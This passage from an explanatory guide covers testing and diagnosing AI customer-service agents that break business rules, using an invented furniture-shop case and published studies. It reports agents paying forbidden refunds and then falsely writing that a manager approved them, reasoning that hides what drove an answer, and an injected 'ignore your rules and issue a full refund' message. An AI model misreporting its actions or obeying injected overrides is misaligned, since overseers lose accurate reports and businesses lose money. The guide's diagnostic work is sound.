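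If the true rates are 15 and 2.5 per cent, the furniture shop needs roughly 95 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance that Fisher's test will detect the difference. Smaller differences require more runs. On one coding task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimated that detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each model, while distinguishing between agents on the same model would take between 39 and 113. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks significant makes a false alarm more likely.

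### More runs are not more scenarios

Four hundred runs of Ruth's complaint would show precisely how the agent treats Ruth, but little about how it treats a customer with a broken cot. To learn about damage complaints in general, the tester needs different complaints. She could write ten, each about a different item with a part in stock, and run each one 20 times on both versions of the agent.

| Damaged item | Early refunds in 20 runs, old version | Early refunds in 20 runs, new version |
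|---|---|---|
| Lamp, desk, stool, mirror, bookcase | 0 each | 0 each |
| Wardrobe | 1 | 0 |
| Bed frame | 2 | 1 |
| Armchair | 3 | 1 |
| Sofa | 8 | 4 |
| Cot | 16 | 10 |
| All items | 30 of 200 (15%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |

Treating the old version's 200 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary if the tester repeated the whole test. But 24 of the 30 failures come from the sofa and the cot, and a different choice of ten items could easily have changed the result. Miller therefore recommends averaging the runs of each scenario first and calculating the standard error from those averages. For m scenarios with average rates r₁ to r_m and an overall average r, this is

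standard error = √(Σᵢ (rᵢ − r)² / (m(m − 1)))

For the old version it is 8.2 points, more than three times as large. Thinkingbox shows a similar effect. If Opus 5's 10,140 runs were independent, its score would have a margin of about 0.9 points either way. The paper instead resampled whole tasks, keeping all 20 runs of each task together, and got a margin of about 3.7 points.

Ten scenarios are still very few. The textbook interval from the 8.2-point standard error would run from −1 to 31 per cent, but a rate can't be below zero. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model that gave each group of related results its own rate worked well for small samples, but they had generated the data from that same model, which favoured it. For the furniture shop, showing the owner the rate for each item may be more useful than any single interval.

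Scenarios can also be too alike to count separately. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one group when estimating uncertainty. Ten rewordings of Ruth's complaint would likewise count as one scenario for this purpose.

Miller's analysis also shows the limit of what repetition can do. In his example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Even unlimited runs could cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

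A tester comparing two versions can remove much of that remaining uncertainty by running both on the same scenarios and calculating the difference for each one. In the table, the average drop is 7 points. Its standard error is 3.3 points if she compares the versions item by item, and 9.7 points if she treats the two averages as coming from different items. With only ten items, even the 95 per cent interval from the item-by-item comparison just includes zero.

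### False alarms when testing many rules

Suppose the shop has 50 rules and compares two versions of the agent on each, using the 5 per cent standard. Even if nothing has changed, the tester can expect up to two or three apparent changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is as high as 92 per cent. Fisher's exact test is conservative, so the actual figures are somewhat lower.

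The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of rules. With 50 rules, each needs a p-value below 0.001, which makes real changes harder to detect. It is often more practical to retest only the rules that appear to have changed, using fresh runs. The tester can also compare two sets of runs from the current agent, where any apparent change must be a false alarm.

Picking the rule with the most failures causes a related problem. Its count out of 50 is probably high partly by chance, so it will tend to fall in the next test even if nobody changes the agent. If the tester picked Ruth's scenario because of its six failures, she should run the old version of the agent again before crediting the change with the improvement.

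None of this casts doubt on a violation that someone has confirmed by reading the trace. If the agent refunded Ruth without offering a leg, it broke the rule, no matter how many other rules the tester was checking.

### Finding broken rules or measuring one of them

A tester who wants to find as many broken rules as possible should spread the runs across many scenarios. If an agent fails each of 150 scenarios 15 per cent of the time, and each scenario tests a different rule, running each one once would expose about 22 broken rules, whereas running a single scenario 150 times could expose only one. AgenTest spread its runs across rules, averaging three per rule.

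A tester learns little about any particular rule from a wide search. If the agent fails Ruth's scenario 15 per cent of the time, three runs would show no failures about 61 per cent of the time, and one failure in three runs would not show whether the true rate was 5 per cent or 80 per cent. If the owner wants to know how much early refunds cost her, the tester needs many runs of damage complaints, spread over different items and customers. The furniture shop could search widely first, then use most of its runs to test the broken rules that could cost it the most money.

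### From the test to real customers

The fifteen per cent rate applies to customers like Ruth, not to all the shop's conversations, because the tester chose her complaint for its conflict between habit and rule. Miller's formulas assume the questions are a random sample of those the tester cares about, so applying them to hand-picked scenarios does not give a rate for real customers. *One Success Isn't Reliability* likewise says its tasks do not reproduce any company's mix of requests.

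To estimate the rate in service, the tester has to weight each situation by how often it occurs:

rate in service = Σ (share of conversations in a situation × failure rate in that situation)

The tester would need shop records of how many customers report damage, how often a matching part was in stock at the time, and how those customers opened the conversation. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 conversations a month concern damage, and a matching part is in stock for 50 of those. Suppose also that the tester knows the mix of openings from the shop's past complaints and has measured the agent's failure rate for each opening.

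| Customer's opening | Share of the 50 | Early refund rate | Early refunds a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for her money back | 45% | 15% | 3.4 |
| Asks for a new table | 35% | 4% | 0.7 |
| Only describes the damage | 20% | 1% | 0.1 |

That makes about four early refunds a month, or 0.4 per cent of all conversations. A rate anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent in the first row would put the monthly total between two and seven, assuming the other figures are exact. The estimate also assumes that the simulated customers behave enough like real ones.

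The owner can check the test's early refund rate against a random sample of real conversations in which a customer reports damage and the part is in stock. If she reads 50 and finds 12 early refunds, instead of the roughly four expected from the test, the test is probably missing something that her customers do.

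## Finding out why the agent broke the rule

The furniture shop's owner knows how often the agent refunds Ruth too early but not why, and the right fix depends on the cause.

### Checking the test before the agent

The tester should first check the judge's verdict, because the agent did nothing wrong if Ruth turned down a leg before the refund. Next, the tester should check the scenario, since the stock records may list the legs under another table's number. Then the tester should check whether Ruth kept to her description. The refund counts against the agent only if all three checks pass.

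Simulated users often make mistakes, but most are harmless. Barres and colleagues found mistakes in 40 per cent of τ²-Bench's retail conversations and 47 per cent of its airline ones, but they prevented the agent from completing the task in only 12 and 13 per cent. In a later sample of 194 conversations, Sierra found only four with a mistake that serious. A mistake matters to the test of a rule if it changes the correct action. If Ruth mentions her dinner too early, the agent must still offer a leg, but if she claims to have turned one down already, an immediate refund may be right.

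In long tasks, the simulated user can be the main cause of failure. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), 137 of 500 workflows failed with an ordinary simulated user, although the assistant chose the right tool 99.98 per cent of the time. Half of the simulated user's errors were goal drift, such as skipping a step or switching to a fallback too early. With a better simulated user and the same assistant, only 34 workflows failed.

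A language model can do a first sort of failed runs by cause. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) had one attribute failed τ²-Bench runs to the agent, the user or the environment. Researchers reviewed three batches of 100 runs to refine the categories, and the last batch needed only one correction. The results also show that adding detail to the simulated user can distort the diagnosis. With a plain simulated user running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the share of failures attributed to the user differed by 12 percentage points from the share with real people. With one published method of adding personas, the difference was 62 points.

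Some failures have more than one cause. Seshadri and colleagues blamed both the agent and the customer for 2.2 per cent of failed conversations with simulated customers and 11.1 per cent of those with people.

### Stated nowhere, ignored or misapplied

To sort the violations that AgenTest had exposed, Quan and colleagues asked whether the system prompt or a tool definition stated the rule and, if so, whether the agent tried to follow it. The table shows the number of broken rules for DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the slash and for Qwen-3.8-Flash after it.

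| What the agent did | Rule stated nowhere | Rule stated and ignored | Rule attempted and misapplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on another customer's record | 8 / 9 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Acted despite a condition or limit that forbade it | 4 / 5 | 5 / 2 | 4 / 15 |
| Acted before a required check or confirmation | 0 / 0 | 7 / 15 | 5 / 10 |
| Used an invalid or unsupported value in a tool call | 31 / 28 | 11 / 14 | 1 / 4 |
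| Handed over to a person at the wrong time, or acted afterwards | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 9 |
| Stated unsupported facts or left out required ones | 0 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 7 |
| Total | 45 / 44 | 27 / 32 | 17 / 45 |

An agent can't break a rule that nobody gave it, as in the first column of counts. When the airline's agent added a bag to Bob's reservation at Alice's request, it failed the airline, but the fault was a gap in the specification. The agent may have filled that gap out of habit. To find out whether the habit also overrides a written rule, the business has to write the rule down and test again.

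The other two labels do not prove a habit either. "Ignored" means only that the agent made no visible attempt to follow the rule. It may have overlooked the rule in a long prompt or given priority to another instruction. "Misapplied" covers an agent that misreads a date or misunderstands an ambiguous word, as well as one that bends the rule to fit what it would have done anyway. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.93), but their agreement does not establish why the agent broke the rule.

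Both models had the same prompts, tools and rules, yet the Qwen agents misapplied 45 rules and the DeepSeek agents 17. The choice of model evidently matters, but these counts don't show which part of a model's training made the difference.

### Why reading the trace is not enough

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by labelling finished transcripts. In one set of attacks on agents, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks they could classify had reached the agent through an online service's response. But 84.6 per cent of the tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure doesn't show that agents are too trusting of such responses. Likewise, if nine in ten of the furniture shop scenarios have an angry customer, finding that nine in ten early refunds go to angry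 customers is little evidence that anger causes them.

Language models are also poor at finding the step that caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on one standard test of this was about 14 per cent.

### Changing one thing at a time

A better way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the agent again. Each change in the table leaves everything else the same.

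| Change | If the early refund rate changes clearly | If it hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | The rule was affecting the agent | The agent was hardly using the rule |
| Reverse the rule | The agent follows the rule's content | The agent acts the same whatever the rule says |
| Restate the rule just before the decision | The agent had probably lost track of it | Forgetting is an unlikely cause |
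| Supply the stock figure | The agent had not established the fact | The agent refunds although it knows there are legs |
| Paraphrase the rule | The original wording was probably unclear | The wording is an unlikely cause |
| Remove unrelated text from the prompt | The length or another instruction interfered | The cause lies elsewhere |
| Change the earlier turns | Something in the conversation encouraged the refund | The conversation so far matters little |

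All the shop's results below are invented. With the rule in place, the agent refunded Ruth too early in 6 of 40 runs. When the tester deleted the rule, the agent refunded her at once in 36 of 40. The 95 per cent interval for the second rate is about 77 to 96 per cent, far above the interval for the first, so the rule makes a difference. The agent's tendency to refund at once could come from training, but also from another line in the prompt, such as "keep customers happy". To check, the tester can delete that line and run the test again.

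It does not follow that the habit overpowered the rule in the six early refunds. Suppose the agent overlooks the rule in a share m of its runs, acts in those as if the rule did not exist, and otherwise follows it perfectly. Then

0.9 × m = 0.15

and m is one sixth. An agent that overlooks the rule in one run out of six would therefore give as many early refunds as one that always takes the rule into account but sometimes follows the habit anyway. In both cases the habit determines what happens when the rule fails, but a timely reminder should help only the agent that overlooks it.

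### Replaying the conversations that went wrong

Six failures in 40 runs are too few to compare several changes. Even a drop from six to one could be due to chance. The tester can learn more by going back to the six failed conversations, changing one thing just before the decision, and rerunning the agent from that point many times.

To find out why the agent broke a rule, the tester has to find the step where it decided to. In one of Shah's examples, a customer-service agent reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call only carries out a decision already made. To locate that decision, Shah restarts the run from each step several times and picks the last step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. An earlier step can seem responsible only because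 restarting there also lets the agent redo every later decision.

Suppose that in Ruth's case, restarting just after the order lookup avoids the early refund 60 per cent of the time, while restarting after the agent has written "I'll refund the £240 now" never does. The agent then commits to the early refund between those two points. The method can also force a different action, alter a tool's result, edit the conversation or swap the model. Shah checked it only on artificial cases with known causes.

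*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test. A language model suggests several replacements for a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. This test would often pick out the wrong step when an agent's behaviour varies this much. If the agent avoids the early refund in 60 per cent of unedited continuations, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of three irrelevant replacements would appear to fix the problem.

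The furniture shop's tester therefore compares every change with unedited continuations from the same point. She restarts each of the six conversations just after the order lookup and continues it 20 times for each version.

| Change | Early refunds in 120 continuations |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| Rule repeated just before the decision | 44 |
| Rule paraphrased | 46 |
| Unrelated rules deleted | 45 |
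| Ruth's complaint made calmer | 41 |
| Stock figure supplied (14 legs) | 9 |
| Irrelevant order detail of the same length supplied | 47 |

The unedited rate is 40 per cent rather than 15 because the tester chose conversations that had already gone wrong. Only adding the stock figure makes a large difference. Adding an irrelevant detail does not, so the effect doesn't come just from adding text. Forgetting, unclear wording and Ruth's temper look like minor causes at most. The agent seems to default to a refund when it has not checked whether a leg is available. But a line about fourteen legs also hints at what to offer, so the result shows where the agent goes wrong without fully explaining why it skipped the check. The 120 continuations come from only six conversations, so the tester should look at each conversation separately.

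Restoring a conversation exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a low failure rate and in 20 at a higher one. The saved files left out the position of the random number generator, an error that comparing the copies only with each other would have missed.

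Edits to the conversation also have to match the data. If the agent has refunded a lamp, deleting its message about the refund but leaving the refund in the order system creates a situation that could not have arisen normally. Keeping the words and changing who seems to have written them can be better. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected a false claim 23 to 93 points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory rather than from their own reasoning.

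### How a correct decision can lead to a violation

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough diagnosis of this kind in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. They asked whether an agent that correctly makes an exception becomes more likely to make the next one wrongly. The same concern applies to the furniture shop when a customer has several damaged items.

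In their tests, a cloud system sends the agent a queue of ten requests, and the agent can carry out each request, skip it or ask the user. One kind of queue contains refunds. The seventh refund exceeds the agent's approval limit and has no manager's approval, so paying it is a violation. The two versions of this queue differ only in the third refund. In one, it also exceeds the limit but has a manager's approval, so the agent may pay it. In the other, it is an ordinary refund. Other queues involve deleting files that may be under legal hold and removing software packages that may still be in use.

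The effect of the earlier item is

Δ = P(V | x₃ = look-alike) − P(V | x₃ = ordinary)

where V is a violation at the seventh item, x₃ is the third item, and a look-alike is an item that resembles the forbidden one but has permission. An agent that judged every item on its own record would have a Δ of zero.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 models from nine developers. The safe rate, the share of runs without a violation, fell for every model. The table shows four of the models, along with the results of the training remedy described below.

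| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | After a look-alike | After a look-alike, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.6% | 67.2% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% | Not retrained |

The published figures are each model's largest effect among the sampling settings tested, so they are towards the high end. The smallest effect was in Seed-OSS-36B, with four violations in 1,536 runs compared with none.

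To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the agent's history to show that it had skipped the look-alike, but left the look-alike and its approval in place. Most of the models they tested then became more likely to skip the forbidden item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth as much effect, so the agents were not simply repeating any earlier action.

Next, the researchers wrote each item's status beside it. This removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested, more than restating the rule did where they compared the two. The label isn't a practical remedy because it gives the agent the answer, but the result shows that the agents were carrying over their decision about the look-alike instead of applying the rule to the current item.

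One look-alike was enough to make the agent break the rule, and three more added little. The look-alike's similarity to the forbidden refund also mattered. Qwen3.5-4B never paid the forbidden $2,400 refund without a look-alike, but it did so in 13.5 per cent of runs after an approved refund of $210 and in 56.2 per cent after one of $2,150.

These main tests leave the rule out of the prompt, so the agent has to infer it from the records. Under Quan and colleagues' scheme, the violations would count as "stated nowhere". In a check closer to the furniture shop's problem, Tian and colleagues added a rule to τ²-Bench's telecom tasks against lifting a line's suspension after its contract had ended. Nemotron broke the rule in 237 of 384 runs after correctly lifting another suspension, but in only 18 of 384 after turning on roaming for another line. The three other models showed smaller increases.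 The agents in this check could reason before acting, unlike those in the main tests.

All 13 models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, and a larger model may behave differently. The furniture shop can test its own agent the same way, with two versions of a conversation. In one, the customer first reports a broken lamp for which the shop has no part, and the agent correctly refunds it. In the other, she first asks when the lamp will arrive. In both, she then reports the split table leg. If the agent refunds the table more often after refunding the lamp, its earlier decision is contributing to the failure.

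Tian and colleagues' remedy, Paired Decision Distillation, trains affected models to copy Qwen3.8-27B, which is much less affected. Qwen3.8-27B works through queues that each contain a permitted look-alike and a forbidden item, and the other models learn its replies at four points in each queue through a small set of added weights. After training, all eleven models had safe rates of at least 99.9 per cent after a look-alike, and they still carried out the permitted requests.

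When the researchers left the paired look-alikes out of the training queues, the safe rate of granite-4.2-8B fell from 81.8 to 42.1 per cent. The remedy also worked for most models on two new kinds of task, but there it removed only about 9 per cent of the effect in Nemotron-Cascade-2. To use the remedy, a business must be able to change the model's weights, which rules out many models available only through a developer's service.

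### What the agent's own explanation is worth

The agent may give a false answer if asked why it refunded Ruth. In one of Tian and colleagues' refund tests, Qwen3.5-9B paid the forbidden $2,400 and then falsely wrote in its summary that the refund "had manager approval". In the matching queue without the look-alike, the same model pointed out that the approval was missing and asked what to do. In another run, Nemotron classed the forbidden refund as a violation, paid it anyway and later wrote that a manager had approved it.

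The reasoning a model writes before it acts could be better evidence, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that logically correct steps can have nothing to do with what produced the answer. Researchers test this by giving a model a hint and checking whether its reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers. In the finding closest to the furniture shop's problem, the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models often give in to a user's mistaken belief, even when they have the correct knowledge, and then produce plausible reasons for agreeing.

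The reasoning can still be useful. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that other researchers have found that explanations help predict what a model will do, although it is hard to know when they will be wrong. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study with evidence that reasoning models explain themselves more faithfully than other models, but the study covered only one kind of hint on one set of questions. *Lie to Me* also describes a more direct check, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake. If none of these changes affects the answer, the model probably did not depend on the reasoning.

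The tester can treat the agent's reasoning as a suggestion for the next experiment. Suppose that before an early refund, the agent writes that a new leg might take weeks to arrive. The tester adds next-day delivery of spare parts to the order record and replays the conversation several times. If the agent now offers Ruth a leg much more often than in the unedited replays, the delivery time probably mattered. If it refunds her just as often, the tester has to look for another cause.

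## Changing the agent, the tools or the rule, and testing again

The replays at the furniture shop pointed to a missing fact, so the owner should start by showing the agent the stock figure. Other causes call for other changes:

| Cause | Change | Main cost | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the rule down | Add it to the policy document | The owner's time | Other rules, as the prompt gets longer |
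| The wording is unclear | Rewrite the rule | The owner's time | Cases that the old wording handled correctly |
| The agent lacks a fact or loses track of the rule | Put the fact or the rule in a tool result | A small software change | Conversations in which the reminder doesn't apply |
| The agent reads the rule but sometimes ignores it | Block the forbidden call in code | Programming and upkeep | Service for customers who qualify for an exception |
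| The rule depends on what the customer said | Have a second model check each call | Fees and delays | Correct actions that the checker misjudges |
| The habit persists, and the business can train the model | Train the model | Training examples and computing | Later changes to the rule |
| The rule doesn't serve the business | Change the requirement | Whatever the old rule saved | Tests that still expect the old behaviour |

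### Changing what the agent reads

Adding a missing rule to the policy document takes almost no effort, but a longer prompt can make the agent follow its other rules less reliably. Stricter wording can also make the agent refuse refunds that customers should get.

Developers can put a fact or a rule in a tool result, so that the agent sees it just before making a decision, and only in the conversations that need it. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, describe such a change to the support chatbot at DoorDash, a food-delivery company. The chatbot received so much raw data that it misread fields and suggested policies that did not exist. The developers added a step that condenses the tool results into a short structured summary, and tried dozens of versions in simulation. Some left out details that the chatbot needed,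 and others were still too cluttered. They eventually cut the chatbot's errors of this kind by 90 per cent in simulated conversations. Warne and colleagues say that the improvement carried over to real conversations, but give no figures.

The furniture shop can make a similar change by adding two sentences to the end of the result the agent sees when it looks up an order: "Spare parts for this item in stock: 14. If the item is damaged, offer a part before any refund." After this change, the agent refunded Ruth too early in one run out of 40 instead of six (both numbers are invented), a difference that chance could still explain.

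For longer procedures, *PolicyGuide* gives the agent one step at a time. GPT-5.4 first turned each τ²-Bench policy into a flow chart, which the researchers checked by hand. Each time the customer writes, a second model uses the conversation and tool results to find the first step on the chart that the agent has not completed, then sends the agent that step as an instruction. For Ruth, the instruction might be "Offer the leg and wait for her answer."

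With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the average pass^4 over the three businesses rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The airline's score rose from 0.46 to 0.62, and the small gain in retail was not statistically significant. About 54 per cent of the requirements in the telecom policy concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5 per cent in the other two policies, so the chart could help much more there.

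The researchers also ran versions with one part missing. The table gives pass^4 on the 50 airline tasks and on smaller sets of 40 retail and 40 telecom tasks.

| Business | No guide | Chart in the agent's own prompt | Second model with the written policy | Second model with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 0.575 | 0.350 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
| Telecom | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.675 |

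Giving the agent the whole chart at the start did not help it complete permitted changes in any of the three businesses, and in retail the agent did considerably worse than with no chart. The agent evidently benefited from getting the right step at the right time, and a better-organised policy document would probably not have had the same effect.

Even with a second model as a guide, the telecom agent solved the problem and followed every required step in order in only 56.2 per cent of runs, compared with 17.5 per cent without the guide. In an audit of 18 failed runs, ten failed because the guide prompted the agent to hand the customer over too soon.

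The second model costs about $0.40 per conversation. The furniture shop has 1,000 conversations and about four early refunds a month (both figures are invented), so it would pay $400 a month to prevent at most about four refunds. Adding a line to the order-lookup result costs almost nothing, and the damage rule has only two steps.

### Enforcing the rule in code

An agent can still ignore a rule it has just read. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested a rule much like the furniture shop's in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They work for Skilder, which makes one of the systems in the test. A business customer asks for a refund after a service outage. The agent must check what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent must offer a 50 per cent credit. It may refund up to $500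 only if the customer declines the credit as well.

The agent's instructions were to fetch this policy with a tool. In two of the five setups, code also rejected the refund call until the agent had opened the ticket and made both offers. Six models each tried the task five times in each setup, which gives 30 runs per row.

| How the agent gets its tools | Order enforced in code | Runs with an early refund | Runs that fully succeeded |
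|---|---|---|---|
| All tools listed at the start | No | 9 | 20 |
| A coordinator passes work to specialist agents | No | 18 | 9 |
| The agent loads the tools for one role at a time (Skilder) | No | 5 | 25 |
| All tools listed at the start | Yes | 0 | 27 |
| The agent loads the tools for one role at a time (Skilder) | Yes | 0 | 24 |

Loading tools by role may have reduced early refunds, but the drop from nine to five in 30 runs could easily be chance. The code eliminated them in both setups that used it, so a business could get this benefit without Skilder's way of delivering tools.

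The code blocked a refund in 20 of the 60 runs. In six of those, the agent never completed a valid refund, so the customer went without one that the policy would have allowed after the missing steps. In a related test, models often offered the extension in words but did not call the tool that records the offer. A block that relies on such records would stop a refund even though the customer had heard and declined the offer.

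The furniture shop would face the same problem. Its refund function can look up the stock, but it cannot check whether Ruth has turned down a replacement leg. The owner could add a tool for the agent to record her answer, and have the refund function check for that record. The agent could not then refund the table without recording an answer, but it might fail to record the answer she gave or record one she never gave.

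An agent may also respond to a block by doing something else the business doesn't want. In another of Stettler and colleagues' tests, a customer demanded an immediate refund of $1,200, and the agent should have referred the request to someone with more authority. Code capped refunds at $500. No larger refund went through in 60 runs with Skilder's system, but in nine of them the agent paid out $500 even though the customer had not agreed to accept the smaller amount. If the furniture shop blocks only refunds, its agent might give Ruth £240 in store credit instead.

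Code is still the best choice for a rule about amounts, ownership or the order of tool calls, because it gives the same result every time, whatever the customer says. But many rules depend on context. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) examined 43 requirements in τ²-Bench's airline policy and found that 29 depended on the conversation or on the results of earlier tool calls.

A check that sees only the proposed call cannot apply such a rule correctly, because a £240 refund for Ruth looks the same whether or not she has declined a leg. Let A be the proposed call, H everything that came before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy. Kang and colleagues show that hiding H from the check raises its lowest possible average squared error by

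E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

The extra error is the average variance in p among identical calls with different histories. In an invented example, 30 of 100 identical refund calls come after the customer has declined a part, and the other 70 come too early. The extra error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the check blocks these calls, it turns away 30 customers who are allowed a refund, and if it allows them, it lets through 70 early refunds.

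Kang and colleagues measured the damage such checks can do by testing ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a written policy into code. On airline tasks that required a permitted change, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^4 dropped from 0.50 to 0.19 with ToolGuard. The agent refused forbidden requests slightly more reliably, but its overall score fell from 0.72 to 0.58. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, ToolGuard raised the overall score from 0.46 to 0.52. A business that changes its agent's model therefore also has to retest its safeguards.

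### Adding a checker that reads the conversation

In PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' own system, a second model reads the whole conversation before each tool call that would change data. It compares the call with the policy and a checklist for that tool, then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

| Agent's model | Airline pass^4 without a checker | With ToolGuard's code | With PolicyGuard |
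|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

PolicyGuard did not reduce the score on permitted changes for any of the three models, but this depended on the checker seeing the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a simpler version of the checker, none of the 104 runs that required a permitted change succeeded.

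Using a separate checker also helped. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed calls with the same policy and checklist, its score reached only 0.50. The separate checker ran on the same model as the agent, so it could still share the agent's habits. A checker that tends to placate customers might treat "I want my money back" as declining a leg, so its instructions must also include the owner's definition of "declines".

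A cheaper checker cut the cost of a run by about 13 per cent, but it also reduced the gain for GPT-5.4 from 12 points to 6. PolicyGuard also checks only tool calls that change data. It would not stop the furniture shop's agent from promising Ruth a refund, and if it blocked the refund afterwards, the shop would break that promise. This limit probably also explains why PolicyGuard barely helped in telecom, where pass^4 rose from 0.193 to 0.202. Much of the telecom work is guiding customers through repairs on their own phones, which involves no tool calls that change data.

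The furniture shop can divide this work between code and a model as it does when judging traces. Whatever blocks a refund should give the agent the reason, and the agent should be able to pass the customer to a person if it cannot resolve the problem. The owner would need to count those handovers, because a block that sends every damage complaint to her staff would be expensive.

### Training the rule into the model

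A business that can change its model's weights can try to train a habit out of the model, as Tian and colleagues did for agents that wrongly repeated an exception. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the whole policy document into the model, mainly to shorten the prompt.

Their method first has a language model sort the policy into facts, rules of behaviour and conditions. It then writes training material for each: paraphrases and questions for the facts, sample replies for the rules of behaviour, and many worked cases for the conditions. The agent's model trains on this material and then on complete examples of solved tasks. After that, its prompt contains only a short identifier for the policy.

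Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B on τ-bench, modified so that the customer's whole request came in one message. The model succeeded on 26.96 per cent of tasks with the policy in its prompt, 23.48 per cent after training on solved tasks alone, and 28.70 per cent after the full method. These percentages match 31, 27 and 33 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, so the full method probably solved two more tasks than the model with the policy in its prompt, in a single run. The clearer benefit was that the input became 34.8 per cent shorter.

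The trained model usually failed when the rules changed. On artificial tasks, it succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time when Liu and colleagues gave it new instructions that overrode part of the policy, and at most 8 per cent when they replaced the whole policy. The untrained model, with the rules in its prompt, succeeded 53 per cent of the time.

Training had, in effect, turned the old policy into a habit. If the furniture shop trained its agent to offer parts first and the owner later decided to offer refunds first, she would have the original problem in reverse. Each time she changed the rule, she would also need new training examples and expensive hardware; Liu and colleagues used eight high-end graphics processors. Training makes more sense for a rule that will stay the same for years than for one that depends on the price of parts.

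### When the habit is better than the rule

An agent's habit can serve the business better than the written rule. Choi and colleagues give the example of an airline whose policy offers $50 for a delay only if the customer asks to change the flight, although the airline meant to compensate anyone affected. An agent that habitually compensates unhappy customers would do what the airline intended. Enforcing the written rule in code would more consistently exclude customers the airline meant to compensate.

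Choi and colleagues found three kinds of gap in τ-bench's policies. Some rules give examples that the agent takes for a complete list. Others leave out a valid exception, such as exchanging a broken item for an identical one. A third group makes one thing depend on another when the two should be separate, as with the $50.

Choi and colleagues then tested whether an agent could learn to correct such gaps. After each task, the agent received feedback on whether its result was right and what it should have done. A second model read the trace and feedback, then revised a set of notes that the agent could consult. For each gap, they wrote three further tasks: one simpler, one with a different customer and one with added complications. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results on these further tasks for the airline.

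| What the agent had | Success on a single run | All four of four runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy only | 1% | 0% |
| Notes based on pass or fail alone | 31% | 0% |
| Notes based on pass or fail with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| Clarifications written by people | 90% | 87% |

The explanations made a large difference, but the agent was far more consistent when people had written out the correct rule. A business that knows what its rule should be is better off putting it in the policy document than having a model infer it from corrections.

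One of the corrections also went too far. The airline's policy let insured customers cancel for health or weather reasons, and the feedback said that another unforeseen reason should count as well. The revised notes then allowed a customer who had simply changed his mind to cancel, so the model had to revise them again.

Choi and colleagues assume that a trusted developer or tester provides the feedback. In their experiment, the feedback came from τ-bench's disputed answer keys. An agent that learns from feedback will learn the tester's errors as readily as it learns the owner's wishes. The tester can report that a rule seems to produce bad results, but the business owner should decide whether to change it.

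The furniture shop's owner might have good reason to change her rule. Suppose 70 per cent of customers accept a leg if it arrives the next day, and a returned table is worth nothing to her (all figures are invented). Offering the leg first costs her an average of 0.7 × £9 + 0.3 × £240 = £78.30 per complaint, compared with £240 for an immediate refund. If the leg takes three weeks, perhaps only 20 per cent accept, and the average cost rises to £193.80. The rule then saves her about £46 per complaint, and she may decide that this isn't worth annoying a customer who needs a table by Saturday.

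She could add that the agent may refund immediately if the part would arrive after the date the customer needs the item. Until she does, the tester should keep counting those refunds as violations. After the change, the scenario with a three-week delivery becomes a control in which an immediate refund is correct.

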